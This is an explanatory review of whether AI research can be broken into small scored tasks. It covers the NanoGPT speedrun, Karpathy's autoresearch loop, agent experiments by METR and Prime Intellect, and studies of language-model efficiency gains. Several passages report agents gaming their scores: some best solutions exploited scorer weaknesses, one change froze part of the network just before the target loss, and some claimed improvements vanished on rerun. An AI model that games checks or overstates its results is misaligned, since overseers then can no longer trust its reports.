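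Something similar happened when the team wanted the model to switch between short answers and extended reasoning during a conversation. The team wrote a new test, found that the model failed badly after the first turn, and made training data that largely fixed the problem. Fixing it became a benchmark-sized task only after people had decided what to test. Choosing how much English performance to give up for code doesn't fit the reply either, because a test can measure both but can't determine which matters more.

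The hardest case for the reply is one where the scores already existed. After the release, Hugging Face used reinforcement learning to improve SmolLM3's short-answer mode in mathematics. The model raised its score by writing long chains of reasoning, which defeated the purpose of the mode. A penalty on long answers fixed this, and the model scored nearly twice as high on a mathematics competition as it had with the earlier training method. But when the team tried to train both modes together, each needed its own penalty and training became unstable. Lambert describes this kind of difficulty, where several measurable goals are harder to reach together than one at a time. However, the case doesn't show that people have a skill for this that agents lack, because the team hadn't solved the problem either at the time of writing.

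## Small gains found one at a time: the NanoGPT speedrun and autoresearch

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, is judged only on training time, whereas the SmolLM3 team had to make one model good at many things. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100 processors until its validation loss (its loss on held-out text) is 3.28 or lower. They start from a copy of GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and may change the architecture, the optimiser and the low-level code. The target matches Andrej Karpathy's earlier reproduction of GPT-2, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*.

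### How the record fell

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, according to METR's April analysis (2026). Each record cut the time by 4% to 5% on average, but progress was uneven. The time reached three minutes by January 2025, stayed near that level until July, then fell another 20% within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

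METR sorted the changes by where each idea came from, with help from an AI coding agent.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | Switching to a faster attention library |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | Skip connections borrowed from image models |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times | The Muon optimiser |

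The three factors multiply to roughly the whole speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for a little over half of it and inventions for about a seventh. This seems to support Clark's view that persistence matters more than new ideas, but somebody outside the contest had to invent the imported techniques, and the record doesn't include that work. The contest also came to depend more on its own inventions, which made up only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

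Each contestant starts from the current record, so a new change has to improve a program that already includes the earlier ones. The contest therefore tests at every step whether changes work together, though only within one small program and for one score.

In July, METR (2026) estimated that the later records took about 16 hours of human effort per 1% speed-up, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's analysis of the code changes. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. One contributor spent about 25 hours on a record that gave a 0.7% speed-up, about 20 of them looking for the idea. The estimate leaves out most background reading and discussion, so the actual figure is probably higher.

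### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives this kind of work to an agent. A person writes the instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only the training script. The code that prepares the data and computes the score stays fixed. Data Science Dojo describes the loop:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole script, about 630 lines.
2. It decides on a change and edits the script.
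3. It trains the model for five minutes.
4. It reads the validation score and the peak memory use from the log.
5. If the score has improved, it saves the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

Because every run has the same length, a change that slows down each training step has to make up for the lost steps.

Karpathy then used an agent in this way on nanochat, his code for training a small chat model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks versions by how long they take, again on eight H100s, to beat the largest GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. In January 2026 the best time was 3.04 hours, and Karpathy said that many of the recent improvements had come from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March the best time was 2.02 hours.

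The agent ran for two days, according to Fortune (2026). Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which cut the time by 11%, to 1.80 hours. Most were adjustments to existing parts, such as the optimiser's settings, the initial weights and the regularisation, which discourages overfitting.

The agent found its changes on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy measured the 11% on one with 24. So the changes carried over to a larger model, and from validation loss to a broader score. But this tested only one increase in size, between two small models. Karpathy also reported the result only for all 20 changes together, so some of them may have had no effect at 24 layers, or even done harm.

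How much human work the agent saved depends on how well tuned nanochat already was. At the speedrun's later rate of 16 hours per 1%, an 11% gain would take a person about 180 hours. At the rate METR's figures imply for the early months, when contributors mostly imported known techniques, it would take about 15 hours, or little more than an hour per 1%.

### Telling a 0.6% gain from chance

If twenty equal gains together cut 2.02 hours to 1.80, each one cuts the time by 1 − (1.80/2.02)^(1/20), or about 0.6%. Gains this small are hard to measure because machines differ in speed. In one speedrun submission that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the contributor's machine. The contributor's new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine, a gain of 0.52 seconds, or 0.6%. The maintainer checked that difference and subtracted it from the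 official time.

Loss also varies between runs, because each run starts from different random numbers. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI models and research tools, gives enough figures to estimate this variation. The experiment uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. A new recipe passes if its average loss over eight runs is below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 under the target of 3.28. A recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts, so the 0.00141 margin equals 3.09 standard errors, assuming a normal distribution. The standard error of an eight-run average is σ/√8, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, so σ is about 0.0013.

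Under the stricter bar, the starting recipe needs 3,290 steps instead of 3,250. So 40 extra steps lower the loss by roughly 0.0014, and a saving of 0.6%, about 20 steps, corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.0007 in loss. This gain, δ, is only about half of σ.

To test a change, an agent can run the old and new versions n times each and compare the averages. The difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and the number of runs needed is

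n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ/δ)²

where z₁ depends on how rarely a worthless change should pass, and z₂ on how often a real one should.

| Test | A real 0.6% gain passes | A worthless change passes | Expected passes among 700 worthless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, keep the change if it scores better | 65% | 50% | 350 |
| Eight runs each, 5% false-alarm rate | 28% | 5% | 35 |
| About 45 runs each, 5% false-alarm rate | 80% | 5% | 35 |
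| About 110 runs each, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 80% | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |

Nanochat's noise may differ from the speedrun's, but the same problem arises in any search that tries hundreds of small changes. Karpathy's agent kept only 20 of 700, so most of the rest must have been clearly harmful, or the agent must have required more than one slightly better score. Testing all 20 together is much easier, because an 11% gain is nearly twenty times as large as a 0.6% gain and takes over 300 times fewer runs to detect. The result at 24 layers is good evidence that the set of changes works, but weak evidence that any one of them does.

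Agents can also reduce the noise. In 42 of about 100 runs, Prime Intellect's agents discovered that the loss varies much less when a recipe is repeated with the same random seed than when the seed changes, a fact deliberately left out of their instructions. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed removes much of the variation. If that halves σ, the test needs a quarter as many runs.

Not all agents test their improvements carefully. When METR reran each claimed improvement in its own speedrun experiment more than 40 times, the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared.

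### Agents in the speedrun

In 2025, researchers from Meta and the University of Edinburgh gave agents earlier speedrun records and asked them to reproduce the next one. Even with detailed hints, the best setup recovered only about 46% of the human speed-up on average.

By 2026 agents could find new improvements. METR started six models from a March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use over five days. After reruns, GPT-5.5's final version was about 1% faster than the starting record and Claude Opus 4.8's about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two typical human records. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of their ideas were good enough to merge, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster data loader. But he called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. He would have rejected some as too closely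 fitted to the target, such as one that froze part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28.

METR calculated that GPT-5.5 can spend about $2,300, and Opus 4.8 about $3,300, before people would achieve more for the same money, though both figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Running an agent again doesn't double the gain, because agents seem able to find only some kinds of improvement and would look for the same kinds the second time.

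Prime Intellect ran a much larger search in May, described in its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It used the version of the contest that counts steps, in which contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some settings. Two agents, one built on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, did about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The best public record was 3,225 steps when the search began, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. People lowered it to 2,990 during the search, and the Claude agent reached 2,930.

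The agents had a lot of help, though. They could read proposals people were publishing at the same time, and the final Claude recipe relied heavily on one of those proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules. In its first run, the Claude agent spent about 22 hours idle after deciding it had finished.

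Both agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had the Claude agent remove components from its last recipe one at a time and retune some of the settings, the recipe improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components were hurting it. So even in a search for one score, a change that helped when it was accepted may not keep helping.

For the August experiment, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the best human claim of 2,600. The best runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 covered 54% and 8% of that distance. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

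Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The better models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, and after each gain they checked whether the older components still helped. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Searching for such pairs is practical for agents in this contest, unlike for the SmolLM3 team, because each extra run takes so little compute.

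### Research behaviour in other scored tasks

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 36 tasks, including model development, system optimisation and writing code for graphics processors. Each task gave the agent a working but poor solution, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and an automatic scorer. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, making 756 runs in total.

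The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best of three runs. So retrying narrows the gap between models when there is a good check to pick out the best run.

The agents were good at turning ideas into working code. On model development, the family of tasks closest to the speedrun, they scored 0.985 for this but only 0.743 for keeping their progress and recovering from setbacks. They could nearly always run experiments on these tasks, but had more trouble using the results.

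Li and colleagues also tested how much an agent depends on what it has learned during a task. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with its current solution but without its memory, notes and code comments. They then compared its next version of the solution with that of an agent that had kept them. For six of the seven models, the agents that kept their memory scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.15, which suggests that the steps were not fully independent. Part of the benefit came from avoiding known dead ends, so good written notes might preserve much of it. In some runs, the agent did worse with its memory because it stuck to an early, wrong conclusion.

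Of the 252 best solutions, 111 combined several known techniques, 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring, and only three were new approaches. A language model sorted the solutions, and people reviewed only those it had marked as new, so they may have missed some. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents work more like engineering optimisers than autonomous researchers. But an agent working for a score has little reason to invent anything. In METR's rough estimates for the speedrun, an invented change takes about eight times as much human effort per 1% of speed-up as an imported one.

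### A model for frontier research or a special case?

The speedrun splits well into small tasks because its rules settle most of what researchers usually have to decide. There is only one score, so nobody has to trade speed against another quality. A run takes less than two minutes, so agents have time to repeat runs and try ideas that fail. The goal stays the same for years, which lets contributors build on each other's work.

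Karpathy thinks frontier companies will work in a similar way. In Latent Space's summary, he expects groups of agents to optimise small stand-ins for the real model and promote the best changes to larger sizes. He calls this "the final boss battle" for these companies. A team at Amazon has already reorganised its research around an autoresearch loop. Some speedrun ideas have also reached large models. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon, although the SmolLM3 team decided against it after it proved unstable in tests. METR expects some frontier work to be easy to verify, such as making post-training or inference more efficient.

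Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, see the speedrun and autoresearch as a special case in which agents improve a fixed metric and a program checks the result. They argue that choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would answer a question can't be reduced to raising a score. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods found in its contest would work at larger scale. Muon, the best-known speedrun method to be adopted elsewhere, was a human invention, and agents in the speedrun haven't yet produced one of that kind.

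The evidence supports Karpathy's view for the part of pre-training research where small models can stand in for large ones. The size of that part depends on whether each improvement's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance, stays the same as models grow. Prime Intellect asks whether a series of speedruns with growing compute budgets could lead to a trillion-parameter model. One difficulty, suggested by the noise calculation, is that unless results vary much less between larger runs, confirming a single 0.6% gain at full size would take dozens of runs, and a company can afford only a few. The company could check at full size that the whole set of changes works, but it would have to rely on smaller models to test most of the changes individually.

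## Many small gains or a few large ones: language-model efficiency, 2012 to 2023

If most past progress in language models came from improvements that work equally well at every size, agents could have found much of it in short runs on small models. Those runs would have been a poor guide if the progress came instead from a few changes that help mainly in large models.

### Gains that change with size

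A new method's compute-equivalent gain can be written as a function f(C). If the old method reaches a given loss with C arithmetic operations, the new one needs C/f(C) to match it. One test at any size is enough to measure f if it is constant. For a scale-dependent improvement, f changes with C, so a test at one size isn't enough to determine the gain at another.

The difference is visible in the loss curves. With good settings, loss falls with compute roughly as L = E + A·C^(−a), where E is a floor that reflects how unpredictable text is. Two methods with the same exponent a but different values of A have a constant gain. If the new method has a larger exponent b, then

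f(C) = k·C^(1 − a/b)

for some constant k, and the gain keeps growing for as long as both curves hold.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of past progress assumes that gains don't depend on size. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 models on standard text datasets from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law that multiplies a model's parameters and data by a factor that grows exponentially with the year the model appeared. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

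Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warn that some innovations may help only at large scale. Versions of the law in which the exponents change fitted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether gains depend on scale. One reason is that better methods and bigger training runs arrived together.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) explains how this could mislead. If the Transformer's advantage over the previous architecture were ten times larger at 2025 model sizes than at 2018 sizes, a method that attributes progress to the passage of time would show a tenfold gain over those seven years, even if nobody had improved anything in between. The whole gain would come from making the same design bigger.

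### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one modern part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. For each swap, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

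| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the signal before each block | Normalise it after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

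Multiplying the separately measured gains overstates their combined effect. It predicts that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, but the measured figure was 7.9. Most of the shortfall comes from changes made to the Transformer after 2017. Their separate gains predict a combined factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training curves, instead of curves fitted across model sizes, gives a combined factor of 2.7.

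Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The rest of the modern car is designed for the modern engine, so the swap exaggerates how much the engine alone improved. The same problem affects tests that change one part of a model at a time. Suppose that removing either of two parts doubles the compute needed for training, but removing both only triples it. Each part then appears to give a twofold gain when it is removed from the modern model, but only a 1.5-fold gain when it is added to the old one. Both results are correct, but a research team that ranks ideas by such tests could get a different order depending on which model it starts from.

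### Two changes that pay off at scale

Even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts, tokenisers (the software that cuts text into tokens) and better data included, the small-scale gains multiply to a factor of about 76, far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained series of LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers with four older design choices, in sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

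The two kinds of Transformer improved at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so the newer parts give a roughly constant gain. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067. In the formula above, 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the modern Transformer's advantage. The measured gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

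The other scale-dependent change concerns how to spend a larger budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into a larger model: with ten times the compute, about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Researchers call the switch Chinchilla rebalancing, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained this way. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for its gain, on the assumption that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct. It gives these values:

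| Training compute (operations) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute used by a notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM was a factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply in this calculation, their logarithms add, so each gain can be given a share of the total.

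| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything they treated as constant, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

In this accounting, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the measured progress, so most of it came from applying two ideas at ever larger scales. Mixture-of-experts may also be scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains. One found a factor of about 7 at 10²² operations and the other about 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain was still growing with compute.

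### How solid is the decomposition?

The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times what the largest Transformer tested used, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves set to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The current fits would give roughly a third of that.

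The claim that a few changes dominate is better supported, but the two large changes' 88% share counts only the progress the study could explain. Gundlach and colleagues put the unexplained remainder at a factor of 6.5, which is 22,000 divided by 3,360. This understates the remainder, because Ho's figure of 22,000 starts in 2014 and theirs starts in 2012. Halving the required compute every eight months for eleven years gives a gain of about 93,000, which leaves a factor of 28 unexplained. Even if that whole factor came from small improvements, the two large changes would still account for over 60% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. With the lowest total in the sensitivity test, their share would fall a little below half.

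The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate at several sizes and found that adding a second layer made its performance worse, but they couldn't search every setting. Other studies have found that architecture barely affects the exponent, although Droppo and Elibol did find a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech. But the experiments may also understate the Transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers may be better suited than LSTMs to long texts.

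The measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the reference model, even if every measurement is right. If mixture-of-experts Transformers grow larger each year but never change in design, their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. But it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. A fast measured rate therefore doesn't show that researchers are still finding new methods quickly.

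### Better data and recent progress

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which later work suggests is a large omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using published recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Going from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for going from GPT-2's recipe to OLMo 2's.

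Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The two look less independent in their compute figures. The separate gains multiply to about 44, but the joint gain is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This shortfall is proportionally close to the one between 21.7 and 7.9, although scores at this size are noisy.

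Data improvements fit the view that research splits into small tasks. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of them by training models on different data and comparing the results. But they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and poor text. Forethought cites a supporting study, which found that unfiltered data worked best once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also think a gain of 3.7 understates the work on models, much of which made larger runs possible without making small ones cheaper.

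Nanochat matches GPT-2 seven years later at about a 600th of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a rough guess that data contributed a factor of 8 to this reduction, cheaper hardware 6, better learning algorithms 5 and faster code 2.5. Its author has no experience of training language models and offers the split only as a plausibility check.

Estimates for recent years show faster gains than the 2024 estimate but give less information about where the gains come from. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability. Their main method found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and their other methods found about tenfold and twentyfold. The main method assumes that progress shifts the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. The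 researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the slope may change too, but they had too few frontier models of very different sizes to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The average is a factor of 16 or nearly 60 a year, depending on how capability levels are averaged. Estimates for individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000, so neither average is reliable. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to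 more training compute and finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier.

Epoch AI's informal review of these estimates gives a guess of about tenfold software progress a year, with a range of 2 to 50, once post-training is included. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. According to the review, changes in architecture are unlikely to explain so large a difference, and it suggests that better data and scale-dependent methods both contributed. For the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, it presents better data as the likelier explanation. None of these estimates measures the gains from reinforcement learning well, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it.

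### What a small experiment would have found

Even in the smallest comparison, the Transformer is several times as efficient as the LSTM, so an agent with a few hours and one processor could have picked the right architecture. But the agent would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage at 2023 scale by a factor of about 200.

Chinchilla rebalancing is the more worrying case. It brings no gain at 10¹⁹ operations, so an agent that keeps only changes that lower the loss would not have kept it. The correction came only in 2022, probably because it mattered little before training runs became very large and because finding the error required an expensive set of runs.

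A better test is to train models of several sizes and compare the slopes. This needn't be a large project. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 processors, an old type of chip, and each full series took about 12 hours. An agent could do the same, and a program could check how well the curves fit. But Kaplan and colleagues also fitted slopes and got them wrong. Later studies attributed the errors to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left out embeddings, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length in every run. More careful small experiments might have avoided some of these errors, but a program that scored only the fit would probably not have caught them.

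Small tests can also make a method look better than it turns out to be at larger scale, as they did with MiniMax's less compute-intensive form of attention. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says this happens with many innovations. An agent with thousands of promising small results would have to predict which ones will hold up at larger scale.

In its essay, Forethought predicts that more compute will make good ideas easier to recognise, because a scale-dependent improvement stands out more in a larger experiment. With the compute now available, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. On that view, researchers with large budgets need less judgment than agents confined to small experiments.

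Researchers may also have found methods that work best at scale because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs, but points out that developers expected their compute to keep growing and had good reason to develop methods that would use it. Agents with a fixed amount of compute would look for different methods, and the history of 2012 to 2023 gives little indication of how much progress they would make.

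## How AlexNet, the Transformer and DeepSeek-R1 were made

Estimates of past efficiency gains show how much a few large improvements contributed, but not how researchers found them, so this section looks at the histories of three well-known advances. AlexNet (2012), a network that recognises objects in photographs, led most computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks. The Transformer was published in 2017, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning. All three teams combined parts that mostly existed already and had a score to work with. It is harder to tell whether a score could have led anyone to start those projects.

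### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a convolutional network with 60 million parameters that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, their entry left the correct label out of its top five predictions for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

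The idea came from Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student in Toronto, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written code that trained convolutional networks on graphics processors, but for a much smaller set of images. He spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor, summed it up as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

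A full training run took five to six days, so one machine could finish at most 60 to 70 in a year. Prime Intellect's agents completed far more runs than that in two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Most of AlexNet's parts were older. Researchers had trained convolutional networks since the 1980s, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already moved them to graphics processors. Their network, DanNet, won four image recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that this didn't change the field. Krizhevsky and his co-authors give the measured effect of several components in the 2017 reprint of their paper.

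| Component | Where it came from | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units, a simpler activation function | Earlier work | A small test network trained six times faster |
| A larger network split across two processors | New, but similar to a design by Cireşan's group | Error down 1.7 points |
| Normalising the responses of neighbouring filters | New, but similar to an earlier method | Error down 1.4 points |
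| Varying the colours of the training images | A form of data augmentation, a common method | Error down by over 1 point |
| Overlapping pooling regions, which summarise nearby responses | A variation on standard pooling | Error down 0.4 points |

The error here is the share of images that the network's first guess gets wrong. The last four rows add up to about 4.5 points. On the 2010 version of the contest, AlexNet's error was 37.5%, and the best published result before it was 45.7%. If the gains add, which is doubtful because parts often interact, AlexNet would have beaten the earlier result by nearly four points without any of those four changes. Much of the advantage therefore came from training a large convolutional network on a large dataset.

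Someone could have written down each row of the table beforehand as a checkable task. In a sense the whole project was one, because the contest had invited anyone to lower the error since 2010. The best entries improved only marginally in its first two years. An agent that started from the leading entry and kept every change that lowered the error would have refined a system built on hand-designed image features. Krizhevsky could use the score to confirm that neural networks were better once he had a good one, but he couldn't use it to learn in advance that a year's work on them would succeed. Most experts would have advised him against that work. According to the reprint, a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

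Someone also had to build the benchmark, ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006, against conventional wisdom, and completed it in 2009. Krizhevsky and his co-authors call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Building it would not have earned her a good score on any existing benchmark.

### The Transformer

Before 2017, the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which let the network draw on any word of the original sentence. In self-attention, the words of a single text draw on each other. Several groups were using it by early 2017, usually alongside a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network.

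"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, includes a note on who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed several central parts of the design, including multi-head attention, which runs attention operations in parallel. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Llion Jones wrote much of the early code, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced it with software that greatly sped up the experiments.

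One of Shazeer's proposals, scaling the products used in attention, shows how much a detail can matter. Attention compares words by multiplying two vectors, a query q and a key k, and turns the results into weights. If the d components of each vector are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1, the product q·k has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that large products leave the model with almost no gradient to learn from, so they divide by √d. Earlier tests had found that unscaled products work about as well as the main alternative when d is small but worse when it is large, so an experiment with only short vectors would have given no reason to scale them.

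Team members later described a less orderly process than the note suggests. Uszkoreit began working on self-attention around 2014 and published a first paper on it with colleagues in 2016. He wanted to go further, but his co-authors preferred to apply their existing work to Google's products. The first Transformer models matched the best alternatives to the LSTM but were no better than the LSTM itself. Progress stalled until Shazeer happened to overhear colleagues discussing the project in 2017, joined it and wrote his own version of the code. Uszkoreit said later that such ideas need very careful implementation "to even show any signs of life". After Shazeer joined, the team spent weeks swapping and removing parts of the model, and traced at least one strange result to a mask they had forgotten to apply.

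The paper's table of model variants lists 18 changes to the base model, scored by BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. Using one attention head instead of eight lowers the score by 0.9 points, and cutting the model from six layers to two lowers it by 2.1. Learned position vectors do almost exactly as well as the fixed ones the team chose. The base model trains in 12 hours on eight processors, so each row is roughly a benchmark-sized task. But every row keeps self-attention, so the table can't show the effect of giving up recurrence. An autoresearch loop starting from a good LSTM would probably have rejected that change, because the first models didn't improve the score.

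Uszkoreit did have reasons to persist. A recurrent network needs n sequential steps to read n words, but a self-attention layer handles them all at once, which suits parallel processors. It also connects distant words directly. Anyone could have worked out these advantages before training a model. Other groups were pursuing the same goal. The translation systems ByteNet and ConvS2S replaced recurrence with convolutions, and Kaiser had worked on a related design. Kaiser and Gomez were working on a similar problem in a separate project, which they later merged with Uszkoreit's. Someone would probably have dropped recurrence before long, though not necessarily in favour of attention.

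### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, but it didn't publish the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a way to do this. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped that stage for its first model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The team rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

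For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose all 16 have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them about solving the question.

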